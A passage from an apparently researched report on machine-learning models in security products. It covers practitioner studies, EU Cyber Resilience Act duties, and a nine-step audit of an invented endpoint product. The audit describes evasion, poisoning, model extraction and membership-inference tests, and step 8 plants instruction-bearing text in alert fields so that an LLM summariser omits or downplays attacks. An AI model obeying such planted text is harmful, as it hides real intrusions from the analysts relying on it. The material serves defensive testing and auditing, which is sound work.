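This differs from the 2021–22 interviews, in which people forgave missed attacks, but the tools also do different jobs. A detector works alongside others that may catch what it misses. An assistant that triages alerts works after the detectors, so nothing may be left to catch its mistakes. Most participants therefore wanted the models to err towards raising alarms. Since real attacks are rare, that would return much of the work to the analysts.

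Practitioners still complain that models lack context. One manager's language model kept flagging the nightly backups as stolen data because it had not been told that they were routine. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites other research in which experts were willing to hand over repetitive work, but concerns about trust, transparency, data protection and inconsistent answers limited adoption.

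Thurner's participants often didn't use the safeguards they recommended. Almost all mentioned letting the model look things up in the organisation's own records, but only one reported doing it. All but one distrusted the companies that provide language models, and almost all thought that running a model in-house would prevent leaks. Yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models at work. One CISO said that employees forwarded data to their private email to paste it into ChatGPT. Most participants described human review as standard practice, but a few admitted that they didn't always check. Participants wanted to adopt the models anyway because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice.

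*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of teams that manage software vulnerabilities, in which 46% of respondents mainly used closed commercial models such as ChatGPT or Gemini. When explaining how they checked the output, respondents mentioned expert review far more often than automated safeguards. Checking takes time, and one respondent said that access restrictions on tools could add an hour or more.

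### Who is responsible for the model

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked why companies seldom defend their models against attack. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited on the freelance site Upwork through an advertisement that did not mention security. The participants worked on projects such as sales forecasts, bank products and transcription.

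Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks on models. Only one had implemented a defence, and nobody monitored a model for attacks. In most cases nobody was responsible for the model's security, and several participants thought it was a job for the security staff, the web developers or the company's owner. Security teams rarely worked with the participants, and one data scientist said the two groups lived in different worlds. Another participant, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to fool the models. Participants also lacked time and money, and some said their clients would not accept any loss of accuracy. None knew of a ready-made tool for defending a model.

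These people did not work for security vendors, which employ specialists in attacks. But a developer in the other Mink study said that few people understand both security and machine learning, and Gupta and Galinkin described a similar divide between those who build models and those who deploy them. These accounts are a good reason to ask a vendor who is responsible for the model's security, but they don't show that vendors neglect it.

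Buyers were not pressing vendors about robustness to attack either. Only four of the 18 people in the 2021–22 interviews considered it when choosing a tool, and participants generally thought ML tools were harder to evade than rules. Many of Thurner and colleagues' participants brought up prompt injection and poisoned data without being asked. Awareness has probably grown, but the samples differ too much to measure the change. The 2021–22 interviews excluded the European Economic Area, while Thurner and colleagues' 25 participants were mostly European and included three people who attacked systems for a living.

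The buyers also had not settled who would be responsible for an assistant's mistake. One CISO asked whether it would be the analyst, the manager, the CISO or the vendor, and added that a customer hit by ransomware would want accountability. EU participants disagreed about the law. One was convinced that there were no regulations, while another thought that regulations ruled out much automation.

### What analysts did with an assistant's drafts

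Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, watched analysts at work instead of relying on what they said. Two doctoral students worked in a large university's security operations centre during a 14-month study and built an assistant that investigates an alert and drafts the report. It ran on models hosted inside the organisation and could read data but not change anything. Experienced analysts could choose to use it in the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets (records of alerts). Three of the six analysts accounted for 100 of those tickets.

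In the first four weeks the analysts used the assistant on only three tickets. They didn't trust its written account of what other tools had reported, and one insisted on repeating every query. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each source, and over the next nine weeks or so the analysts used it on 105 tickets. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers kept improving the assistant and didn't run a controlled comparison. They are still a good answer to a problem that one of Thurner's participants raised, that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The model generated the text but could not produce the screenshots, so analysts could check the text against them.

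Analysts used at least part of the draft in 91% of the reports and accepted its verdict in 67% of cases.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst's verdict was milder | Analyst's verdict was more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

The analysts often had context that the assistant lacked. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students at the university commonly set up. But 34 of their 36 corrections made the verdict less severe, and they never overruled a benign verdict.

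All 38 benign verdicts may have been right, but nobody investigated those alerts independently. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant, and managers offered it only to experienced staff. Thurner and colleagues' participants feared wrongly closed alerts more than any other mistake, and a record of accepted drafts would not reveal them. To check for them, an auditor would need someone who hasn't seen the assistant's drafts to reinvestigate a random sample of the closed tickets.

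## What standards and laws ask for

The European practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether any regulation applied to their tools. One law now applies, at least in part, to security software sold in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. These range from toys to operating systems. The law's list of essential requirements doesn't mention trained models, so vendors and auditors have to work out how each general requirement applies to an ML component.

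According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law entered into force in December 2024. Most of it applies only from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, even in products already on the market. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the other requirements unless their manufacturers substantially modify them, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers Of Connected Products* (2026) explains.

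### Who checks a security product

Before selling a product, a vendor has to show that the product meets the requirements. The product's core functionality determines whether the vendor can do this alone. The Act lists some product categories as "important" and divides them into two classes.

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Important, class I | The vendor, if it fully applies an approved standard; otherwise an outside body |
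| SIEM | Important, class I | As for antivirus |
| Firewall, intrusion detection | Important, class II | An outside body |
| Unlisted products | Default | The vendor |

The outside bodies, called notified bodies, either examine the product or assess the vendor's whole quality system. EU countries are supposed to have enough of them by 11 December 2026. A European cybersecurity certificate can replace their assessment. Makers of open-source products in either class may assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

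The lists don't name email filters, vulnerability scanners or alert-triage assistants. The law firm CMS explains that a product has only one core functionality for this purpose, so extra functions don't change its category. *Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025) gives the example of software that automates responses to alerts, which can often do what a SIEM does but doesn't count as one because its core functionality is different. By the same reasoning, a language-model assistant sold separately for triaging alerts would probably need no outside assessment, even though it is exposed to text written by attackers.

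Cloud models count as part of a product if the vendor is responsible for them and the product could not perform one of its functions without them. That probably covers the larger models to which an endpoint product sends doubtful files. But software that customers use only through a browser is not a product under the Act, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live* (2026). A hosted assistant might therefore fall outside the Act, although a separate EU directive on network security covers many cloud services. According to the Act's preamble, the rules on remote processing don't cover the security of the vendor's network as a whole, so a vendor could argue that its training servers are out of scope.

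### Applying general requirements to a model

The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Susceptibility to evasion fits this definition. From December 2027, vendors may not release a product with a known vulnerability that an adversary could use effectively in practice. The Cylance bypass would probably have counted as one, since researchers got altered malware past the running product.

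Every detector misses some files. A criminal who keeps altering a program until one version gets through is exploiting the detector's ordinary error rate. The Act's definition of a vulnerability doesn't separate that from a flaw, but one workable reading would count a trick that works on many malicious files as a vulnerability and a single missed file as an error.

Some of the other requirements are easier to apply. Vendors must limit the attack surface, including external interfaces, so a vendor should be able to justify putting model scores in logs or email headers. Vendors must also take care that outside components don't compromise the product, and keep a machine-readable list of components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Libraries such as PyTorch belong on that list.

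A pre-trained model may not count as a component under the Act, which defines a component as software or hardware, and software as something that consists of computer code. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of them, so a vendor could argue that the model inside it isn't software. The argument would be weaker for a pickle file, which contains instructions, even if it held the same model. Training data are even harder to fit into the definition. An auditor can avoid the dispute by asking for a separate list of outside models and data sources.

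Retraining also raises the question of whether a product has undergone a "substantial modification", a change after release that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. A new malware model has the same purpose as the old one, so most retraining presumably doesn't count. But the vendor has to test the new model to know whether it is easier to evade. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on this concept, among others. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reports that the guidance appeared on 27 July 2026 and runs to more than 80 pages. It isn't binding, but authorities and notified bodies are likely to follow it.

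The vendor's risk assessment must state which security requirements apply to the product and how the vendor meets them. The vendor must keep the assessment up to date for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. Authorities can demand to see it, but customers have no such right, so a buyer's auditor will need a contract that grants access. The instructions customers receive must still describe known circumstances that could lead to significant risks. For an auditor, the assessment is probably the most useful document the Act creates, because it should show whether the vendor considered evasion or poisoning at all.

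### The draft standard for antivirus

The most specific text is *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), a draft standard that the European standards organisation ETSI published in July 2026. The public enquiry ran until 8 October, according to ETSI's *prEN 304 619* (2026). Vendors don't have to follow the standard. But once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a vendor that complies can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and can assess its own product. If no approved standard exists by December 2027, antivirus vendors will need an outside assessment or a certificate.

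The draft requires a product to verify the origin and integrity of certain data, including detection models, both on receipt and before use. Updates must go out in stages where technically feasible, with automatic rollback and a halt to the release if machines start to malfunction. CrowdStrike did not release its detection rules in stages before the July 2024 outage.

ETSI also requires that authorised users be able to review and reverse mistaken blocks, and that the product not permanently block its own essential parts. In corporate and more sensitive settings, a product must also detect abnormal mass blocking and, where feasible, check a detection against several independent indicators before acting on it. Home products don't have to do either, and the requirement sets no maximum false-positive rate.

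If a product can detect malware locally, the draft requires that users be able to switch off telemetry that would tell the vendor a particular file is present. Products that depend on the cloud must instead explain the resulting privacy risk in their documentation. Turning off sample uploads in Microsoft Defender doesn't stop it from sending metadata about detections, so an assessor would have to find out whether another setting does.

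The draft mostly excludes how well the product detects malware. It covers detection logic only where this affects matters such as the attack surface, input checking, the use of high privileges or dependence on outside data feeds. It also excludes the vendor's general system for analysing malware and creating signatures, which would presumably include model training. A product could therefore verify that a model came from the vendor even if the vendor had trained it on poisoned samples. The flawed Cylance model would have passed that check, since the vendor made and shipped it.

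A parallel draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026), also dates from July. Even when it is final, vendors of intrusion detectors won't be able to assess their own products, because those products are in class II.

### What vendors already have to report

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. The reports go through one platform to a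 national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that the event has happened, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026). Discovering a flaw does not by itself require a report if nobody has maliciously exploited it. An attacker taking over the security-update channel would be a severe incident.

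These rules suit ordinary software faults well. Vendors must now report flaws like the ones in Defender that attackers used in the spring of 2026. They may have to report accidents too, because the early warning for an incident must state whether the manufacturer suspects malicious acts. Another faulty update on the scale of CrowdStrike's would probably have to be reported.

Model weaknesses are less likely to lead to a report. A vendor may not learn that its detector passed a malicious file unless someone later investigates the break-in. Poisoned training data might count as a severe incident if it seriously weakened a detector, but the vendor would first have to notice. Skylight Cyber's discovery would not have triggered the duty to report, because the researchers tested the bypass on their own machines. Vendors also can't yet use the platform to report such findings voluntarily. Help Net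 Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) says this function will come in a later phase.

### Why vulnerability records fit models badly

The Act requires a vendor that has released a security update to publish a description of the fixed vulnerability, the affected product, the impact, the severity and advice on remedies. Public catalogues such as CVE hold similar information. This format suits a coding error, which is present in one version and gone from the next, but almost every field is hard to fill in for a flaw in a model.

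The record of the Cylance bypass in AVID (2023), the AI vulnerability database, for instance, names the two affected products and classifies the weakness as an adversarial example. It gives no affected versions, severity or fix, although Cylance had released an update years earlier, and it repeats the disputed word "universal". A customer couldn't tell from this record whether their copy was affected. A more careful editor could have solved part of the problem, but might still not have known which version to list as fixed, because the CERT Coordination Center doubted that the update had removed the underlying weakness.

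Severity ratings are also inconsistent. The low rating of Proofpoint's exposed scores took no account of the harm they might later cause. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide written for Microsoft's own security reviews, does consider later harm. It rates an attack as critical if the attack makes a model return the attacker's chosen label, and compares this to an intruder gaining higher privileges remotely. It rates attacks that flood administrators with false alarms as "important". Membership inference gets no security rating, because the guide calls it "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leaves the response to privacy staff. The guide is seven years old, but it shows how security and privacy teams can each leave a leak of training data to the other.

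A more basic problem is that a record treats a weakness as either present or absent, whereas model weaknesses are a matter of degree. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* got malware past every product it tested, but much more often past some than others, and there is no agreed success rate above which a model counts as vulnerable. A more useful record would give the model's version and threshold, the date of the test, and the attack's success rate on a stated set of files.

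### Personal data and the AI Act

Training data can also bring a model under data-protection law. Dodd and colleagues link membership tests to the "reasonably likely" standard in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which concerns whether someone could single out a person. They argue that measuring attacks at a low false-positive rate fits this standard and recent guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. They cite a 2024 document from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

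This is a remark in a technical paper, not a legal analysis, but if it is right, a vendor can't rule out personal data in a model merely because it consists of numbers. The word "likely" also suggests that the test should assume a realistic attacker. Jebreel and Sánchez's finding that membership inference becomes much weaker under realistic conditions would then help the vendor, if its model resembles the ones they tested.

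Much of a security vendor's training data, such as customers' in-house programs, is confidential but not personal. The Cyber Resilience Act may protect this data better than laws that cover only personal data, since its confidentiality requirement applies to data "personal or other". But the requirement covers data that the product stores, transmits or otherwise processes, and it is unclear whether that includes training records that an outsider infers from the model.

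Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting these requirements, if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately. Complying with ETSI's draft standard may not be enough to demonstrate the required cybersecurity protection, because the draft largely leaves detection logic aside. An auditor of a high-risk product should ask what evidence about the model the vendor used for this part of the declaration.

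### Which risks the rules cover

The table compares the Act and the draft antivirus standard with the voluntary advice in Microsoft's guide. The last column rates only the two EU texts.

| Risk | Cyber Resilience Act | ETSI's antivirus draft | Marshall and colleagues | EU coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Confidentiality and data minimisation | Encryption of stored data; control over telemetry | Access control, query limits, differential privacy | Good for telemetry, thin for models |
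| Opacity | Technical documentation for authorities | Review and reversal of wrong blocks | Tracing a sudden drop in confidence to its cause | Thin |
| Evasion | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Detection logic only as part of the attack surface | Training on adversarial samples; delays between queries | Thin |
| Poisoning | Care with outside components | Checks on a model's origin | Daily checks for unusual changes in training data | Thin |
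| Code flaws | Regular security tests; list of components | Isolated analysis of hostile files; memory protection | Microsoft's ordinary development rules | Good |
| Updates | Secure and prompt distribution | Verification, staged release, rollback | Ability to return to an earlier model | Good |

Most of the well-covered rows are ones an ordinary software audit would handle anyway. Opacity gets the least attention. The Act requires products to record relevant internal activity, which may help an analyst reconstruct what happened, but none of its essential requirements obliges a vendor to explain why a model flagged a file.

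Buyers can fill some of the gaps, since the Act's preamble leaves any public or private organisation free to set stricter requirements for the products it buys. Marshall and colleagues' review questions would be a good start for a purchase contract, particularly those on poisoning: "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Marshall and colleagues also ask who can contribute to the training data, and whether the vendor can quarantine bad samples and retrain the model.

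## How to audit a model in a security product

A vendor's claim must be specific to be auditable. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will keep behaving acceptably under stated conditions, judged by stated criteria. "Our AI stops unknown threats" does not meet this definition because it gives no conditions or criteria. A testable version would give the product and model versions, the threshold, the months in which the test malware first appeared, the share of that malware the product must detect and the number of false alarms it may raise.

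Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on outside components. The researchers have not yet tested whether audits that meet the requirements work better in practice.

Earlier proposals cover parts of an audit. In 2017, *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* called for security models that an auditor can inspect. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues wrote their review questions for Microsoft. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for scoring the severity of attacks on models in production. An auditor can combine these proposals with laboratory tests for leakage, shortcuts and evasion in a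 nine-step procedure.

This example uses an invented product, Tarnwell Endpoint, to show how the audit steps fit together. A small model on each laptop scores every new program. When the score is doubtful, a larger model in the vendor's cloud also checks the program, and the product may upload the file for that check. A summariser built on another company's language model then writes a paragraph about each alert and suggests how serious it is. An insurer with 6,000 laptops is considering Tarnwell. The insurer and all the figures for Tarnwell are also invented, and the pass criteria are examples. A real buyer should set its own criteria before seeing any results.

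### Step 1: List the models, data, privileges and outputs

Bitton and colleagues name 15 parts of a production ML system, from the raw data store to the service that monitors the model's performance. The auditor asks Tarnwell's vendor to fill in this list for each of the three models, and to add where each part runs, what it can read or change, and where its output goes. Bitton and colleagues based their list on general platforms at Uber and Google, so the auditor also has to ask for the hand-written rules and exceptions that can override a model, and for the vendor's instructions to the summariser.

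The test is to install the product on an isolated laptop, record its files and network connections for a week, and compare them with the list. Tarnwell passes if every model file, rule file and destination is on the list and has a named owner. If the laptop sends data to an unlisted address belonging to the language-model company, the insurer learns that the text of its alerts goes to a company with which it has no contract. The same comparison could reveal an undocumented rule file containing exceptions, like the allowlist in Cortex XDR.

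### Step 2: Work out who can reach what

An attacker can have a different level of access to each model. Anyone who buys a Tarnwell licence gets a copy of the local model and can study it offline. Marshall and colleagues warn that this may leave no traffic for the vendor to notice. The same person sees only verdicts from the cloud model, and can reach the summariser only through text that ends up in alerts, such as file names.

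The vendor's access is also limited. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys someone else's model typically has the logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. Even a cooperative vendor therefore cannot show an auditor the internals of the summariser's model.

The auditor asks for the threat model and the vendor's answers to Marshall and colleagues' questions, such as whether the model returns raw confidence scores and what it would take to make the service deny access to legitimate users. The definition of an attack should be broad enough to include attacks that leave the model's accuracy unchanged. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* gives the example of an attacker who sets off many genuine but borderline alarms to wear out the analysts.

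Bitton and colleagues' scores can help to rank the threats. Eight experts compared features of attacks in pairs, including the access an attacker needs and the harm that results, and they agreed closely. Model extraction by queries and some kinds of black-box evasion scored as most severe because they require little of the attacker. Poisoning scored fairly low because an attacker must be able to add to the training set. But Tarnwell's vendor retrains on files that customers upload, so any customer can do this. An auditor should therefore apply the scoring method afresh to each product instead of copying the ranking.

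Tarnwell passes this step if each combination of attacker and model has either a test in a later step or a written reason for leaving it out. This would expose a vendor that relies on the local model staying secret even though every customer has a copy.

### Step 3: Trace the training data

The auditor asks the vendor for a register of data sources. For each source, the register should give the share of the training files that came from it, the contract or notice that lets the vendor use those files, the date by which the vendor must delete them, and who labelled them and when. The auditor should check permission for uploaded files with particular care, because a customer that lets a product upload files for scanning may not have agreed to let the vendor train on them.

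To check the register, the auditor picks 300 files at random from the list that the training program actually reads, and asks the vendor to trace each one to its source, permission and label. If the vendor traces all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the training files are untraceable. Two analysts who cannot see the labels then classify the same files. Tarnwell passes if the vendor traces all 300, none is past its deletion date, and the analysts dispute no more than six labels (2%).

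This test can find labels that one antivirus engine copied from another, or a customer's in-house program that the vendor should have deleted. A small random sample may miss a few hundred poisoned files among millions, so the auditor also needs the vendor's daily counts of new samples by source and malware family. Marshall and colleagues ask whether the vendor could trace a data problem to the point where it entered the dataset. A vendor that can't would struggle to remove poisoned files without throwing out good ones.

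### Step 4: Test for leaks of training data

A membership test requires knowing which files were in the training set, and a vendor may refuse to hand over other customers' files. The auditor can avoid this problem by writing 4,000 varied, harmless programs that resemble in-house business software. The vendor adds a random 2,000 of them to the next training set, then supplies the new model's scores for all 4,000. The auditor runs the strongest membership-inference attack that the budget allows.

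The auditor sets the attack's cut-off so that it wrongly flags at most two of the 2,000 programs left out of the training data (0.1%). Tarnwell passes if the attack then flags no more than 20 of the 2,000 programs included (1%). A failure would suggest that the model memorises unusual programs, such as customers' in-house software. If the vendor claims differential privacy, the auditor can use the same counts to calculate a lower bound on ε and compare it with the claim.

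The summariser needs a separate test. The auditor puts made-up passwords into alerts in one test account, then asks the summariser about them from a second account. If the summariser returns any of them, the vendor is mixing customers' data in the search store, the logs or the training.

A pass does not rule out a deliberate leak like the one Chen and Pattabiraman hid in training code, so the code review in step 7 should include the training code.

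### Step 5: Check that the accuracy is real

The auditor asks for the date on which the vendor first saw each training and test file, the threshold that customers' copies use, and the features with the most influence on the score. The vendor then trains a model on files first seen by the end of March and tests it separately on new files from April, May and June, using the customers' threshold. The model passes if it detects at least 90% of the malware in each month. For example, a vendor's brochure might report 98% detection from a random split, while the audit finds 95% for April, 90% for May and 81% for June. That model fails, and the results show that it needs retraining about every two months.

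To look for shortcuts, the auditor marks the influential features that have no bearing on what a program does, such as text naming a well-known publisher. The vendor then retrains the model without them. If detection of the later malware stays level or improves, the vendor can drop the features permanently. If detection falls sharply, the model depends on things that an attacker can easily imitate. For example, the auditor could require that detection fall by no more than two percentage points.

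The insurer can accept one false alarm per 10,000 harmless programs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, Tarnwell would have to raise no alarm on 30,000 different harmless programs, or at most one on about 47,000. If the insurer has only 12,000 different programs, a test with no false alarms would show that the rate is below one in 4,000. The insurer could add programs from a software archive, but those are less representative of its own network. A buyer should be suspicious of a very low false-positive rate from a vendor that tested only a few thousand files.

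### Step 6: Attack the product within a fixed number of queries

The results of attacks are hard to compare unless the auditor limits the number of attempts. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* describes experiments in which the number of queries needed to copy a model completely varied widely. A simple logistic model took 41 queries on average, a decision tree with 49 leaves took 1,788, and a small neural network with 20 hidden units took 54,100. All three attacks used more information than a bare verdict. According to the paper, an attacker may be satisfied with 90% accuracy, which could take far fewer queries.

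For Tarnwell, the auditor allows 5,000 queries to the cloud model, sent from an ordinary customer account. The auditor allows 500,000 to the local model, because an attacker can run it on their own machine as often as they like. The vendor should hand over its query limits and the logs that would show probing. The auditor needs written permission to test the cloud service before starting.

The evasion test starts with 500 malicious programs that the product detects when unaltered. An altered version counts as a successful evasion only if it still works in an isolated test environment. Within the test's budget, the cloud model should let through altered versions of no more than 25 programs (5%), and the vendor's staff should notice the probing within a day without being warned. The local model will probably do worse, so its criterion applies to the whole product: the cloud model or the behavioural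 rules should catch at least 90% of the programs that get past it.

To test for model extraction, the auditor trains a surrogate model on Tarnwell's answers and compares the two models' verdicts on files that Tarnwell gets wrong. The surrogate should agree with Tarnwell on these files at most ten percentage points more often than an unrelated detector does. Finally, the auditor tries to make the product block altered copies of harmless programs. Tarnwell may block an altered copy, but it fails the test if the block spreads to the genuine version. These tests would catch a reusable bypass like Cylance's, a cloud service that nobody monitors, and a product that an outsider could cause to block a customer's own software.

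### Step 7: Review the code, file formats and updates

The vendor gives the reviewer the code that opens files and loads models, the training code, records of recent releases, and a list of its libraries, model files and data feeds. Anley recommends treating a downloaded model like downloaded code by checking where it came from, requiring a cryptographic signature and scanning it for malware. Anley also notes that if a program builds the path to its model file from text supplied by a user, that user may be able to make it load a different file, possibly one they uploaded. To find this fault, the reviewer needs to trace every way the loader can receive a file name.

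Two practical tests accompany the reading. In the first, the auditor changes one byte of the local model's file on a test laptop and restarts the product. To pass, Tarnwell must reject the altered model, raise an alert and go back to the last good version. The vendor then sends a feature file of twice the normal size to a test group of machines. The file must not crash anything or spread beyond the test group. Tarnwell's model files must also not be in a format that can run code, and new models, rules and feature files must all go to a small share of machines first. Checking these criteria would have revealed the causes of the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures.

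### Step 8: Plant text for the summariser

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testing laboratories, circulated a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) in June and, according to its *Documents* page, adopted them on 2 September. The guidelines are for testing products that protect AI agents, whereas Tarnwell's summariser is itself the target, but much of the method still applies.

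In the June draft, AMTSO advises testers to check first that an attack works without the protection, since a planted text that never has any effect can't show whether the defence works. Testers should also record the model's own refusals separately from attacks the product stopped, because a refusal may disappear when the owner updates the model. Because answers vary from run to run, AMTSO wants testers to repeat runs and report the distribution of outcomes. It also wants them to report false alarms separately and use made-up data instead of real customer records.

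For Tarnwell, the auditor asks for the summariser's instructions, the language model's name and version, and a list of the filters that text passes through. The auditor then makes 300 alerts about staged attacks that the summariser describes correctly when they contain no planted text. Next, the auditor runs the same alerts with text planted in the fields that outsiders control, such as file names and command lines. Some of the planted texts contain orders, while others imitate the log's own format or the company's repair instructions. With the filters on, Tarnwell passes if no more than three of the 300 summaries leave out the attack or make it sound less serious, and if no link from the planted text reaches the analyst's screen. The auditor then repeats the test with the filters off to see how much they contribute.

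The auditor should write new texts instead of relying on the vendor's collection, because a detector may work well only on examples like those it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to spot lies by language models. The networks averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training but only 0.67 on new types, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. More training examples often made the results on new types slightly worse.

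### Step 9: Check the records and the way back

*Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* calls for records of changes, drift and error rates, which also help when a model has to be rolled back to an earlier version. AMTSO (2018) gives examples of what a product's own log might hold, including the event's time and source, the threat classification, the action taken and the version of the last update. For a product with a cloud model, the auditor should also ask for the model's version and score, because the vendor can change that model without updating the installed software.

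The auditor picks 20 verdicts from the past six months and asks the vendor to reproduce each one with the model that made it. Tarnwell passes if at least 19 match and the vendor can return a test group to the previous model within an hour. The auditor also reports a minor finding through the vendor's public contact address. The example criterion for this test is a reply from a person within five working days. Legal deadlines for reporting exploited flaws apply separately.

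Detecting drift requires a fixed point of comparison. The kill-chain paper describes an attacker who supplies borderline cases so that analysts gradually adjust the model in the attacker's favour. The demonstration used pictures of cats and lions, so it is weak evidence about security products, but the risk is easy to guard against. If the vendor compares each model only with last week's, a slow change may never look alarming. The auditor should ask for each release's results on new files and on a reference set that stays the same for a year.

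### How much access each step needs

The insurer can do a useful part of the audit without the vendor's help.

| Step | Access for the full test | What a buyer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | The vendor's documents and a test machine | Record the product's files and network connections |
| 2. Threats | The vendor's threat model | Draw up its own from what the product shows |
| 3. Data | Training files, labels and contracts | See which files the product uploads |
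| 4. Leaks | Scores and a say in what goes into the training set | Check whether the product shows scores; try the summariser from two accounts |
| 5. Accuracy | Dated files and retraining by the vendor | Count false alarms on its own programs; pay a laboratory to test new malware |
| 6. Attacks | Permission and query logs | Test a small number of altered files, if the contract allows it |
| 7. Code | Source code and release systems | Alter the local model file; watch how updates arrive |
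| 8. Planted text | The summariser's instructions and filters | Plant text in its own test alerts |
| 9. Records | Old models and change records | Read the logs; time a reply from the vendor |

Steps 3 and 7, which a buyer can do least about, mainly require information from outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats access to source code, training data and internal test results as a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. A vendor could give an auditor the model's weights and still withhold everything these steps need, so the contract should name documents, data and code explicitly.

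An auditor can't answer some questions from outside the model. When Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a substituted response, networks that saw only the verdict did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, its last hidden layer another 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05, on a scale where guessing is 0.5. A vendor that refuses full access might still agree to provide raw scores, which would help the auditor.

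*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* proposes that vendors use cryptographic proofs to support a claim about a model without revealing it. The auditor still has to decide which claim to check, and for some purposes the literature may offer no ready method. For now, giving an independent expert access under a confidentiality agreement is likely to be easier.

Buyers also have evidence that vendors lack. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. The insurer could run Tarnwell beside its present antivirus for a month and count the attacks that only one of them found. The results would also help answer a question in UK government guidance on buying "intelligent" security tools, which CMS summarises as whether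 the tool brings an overall gain in security.

### How an audit can mislead

The audited version of a model may no longer be in use. Under AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test Plan 2026* (2026), the laboratory tests the latest version available on the day the test begins. That is fair to the vendors, but the results describe only that version. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) is the public record of a test that another laboratory began on 26 May and published on 24 August. It lists exact product versions, such as 4.18.26070.9 for Microsoft Defender, but these don't identify the model running in the cloud. For Tarnwell, the auditor can record the version of each model, rerun a few hundred test files after every model update, and put an expiry date on the report.

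The vendor may also give the auditor a different version from the one customers get. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reports that three testing laboratories withdrew that year's certifications from the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360. The laboratories said that their copies used an engine from a rival, Bitdefender, with Qihoo's own engine switched off, the opposite of the default for customers. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo denied supplying a different version and said it would stop taking part in the laboratories' tests. Tarnwell's auditor can buy a second licence through a reseller and compare the local model files. The auditor can't inspect the cloud model directly, but can send the same files from both accounts and check whether the verdicts differ.

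A weak attack makes any product look strong, so the auditor should first try each attack on an open-source detector that is known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure against Tarnwell is no evidence that Tarnwell is secure. The audit report should also give the number of queries, the computing time and how much the attacker knew, so that readers can tell whether a product is well defended or was only briefly tested.

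An auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays has a reason to avoid losing the next contract, even if they run every test honestly. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti Malware Solutions* (2018) starts from the premise that testers and vendors must keep their independence. But AMTSO itself includes vendors, and people from F-Secure, Avira and Gen Digital contributed to its guidelines on agentic products.

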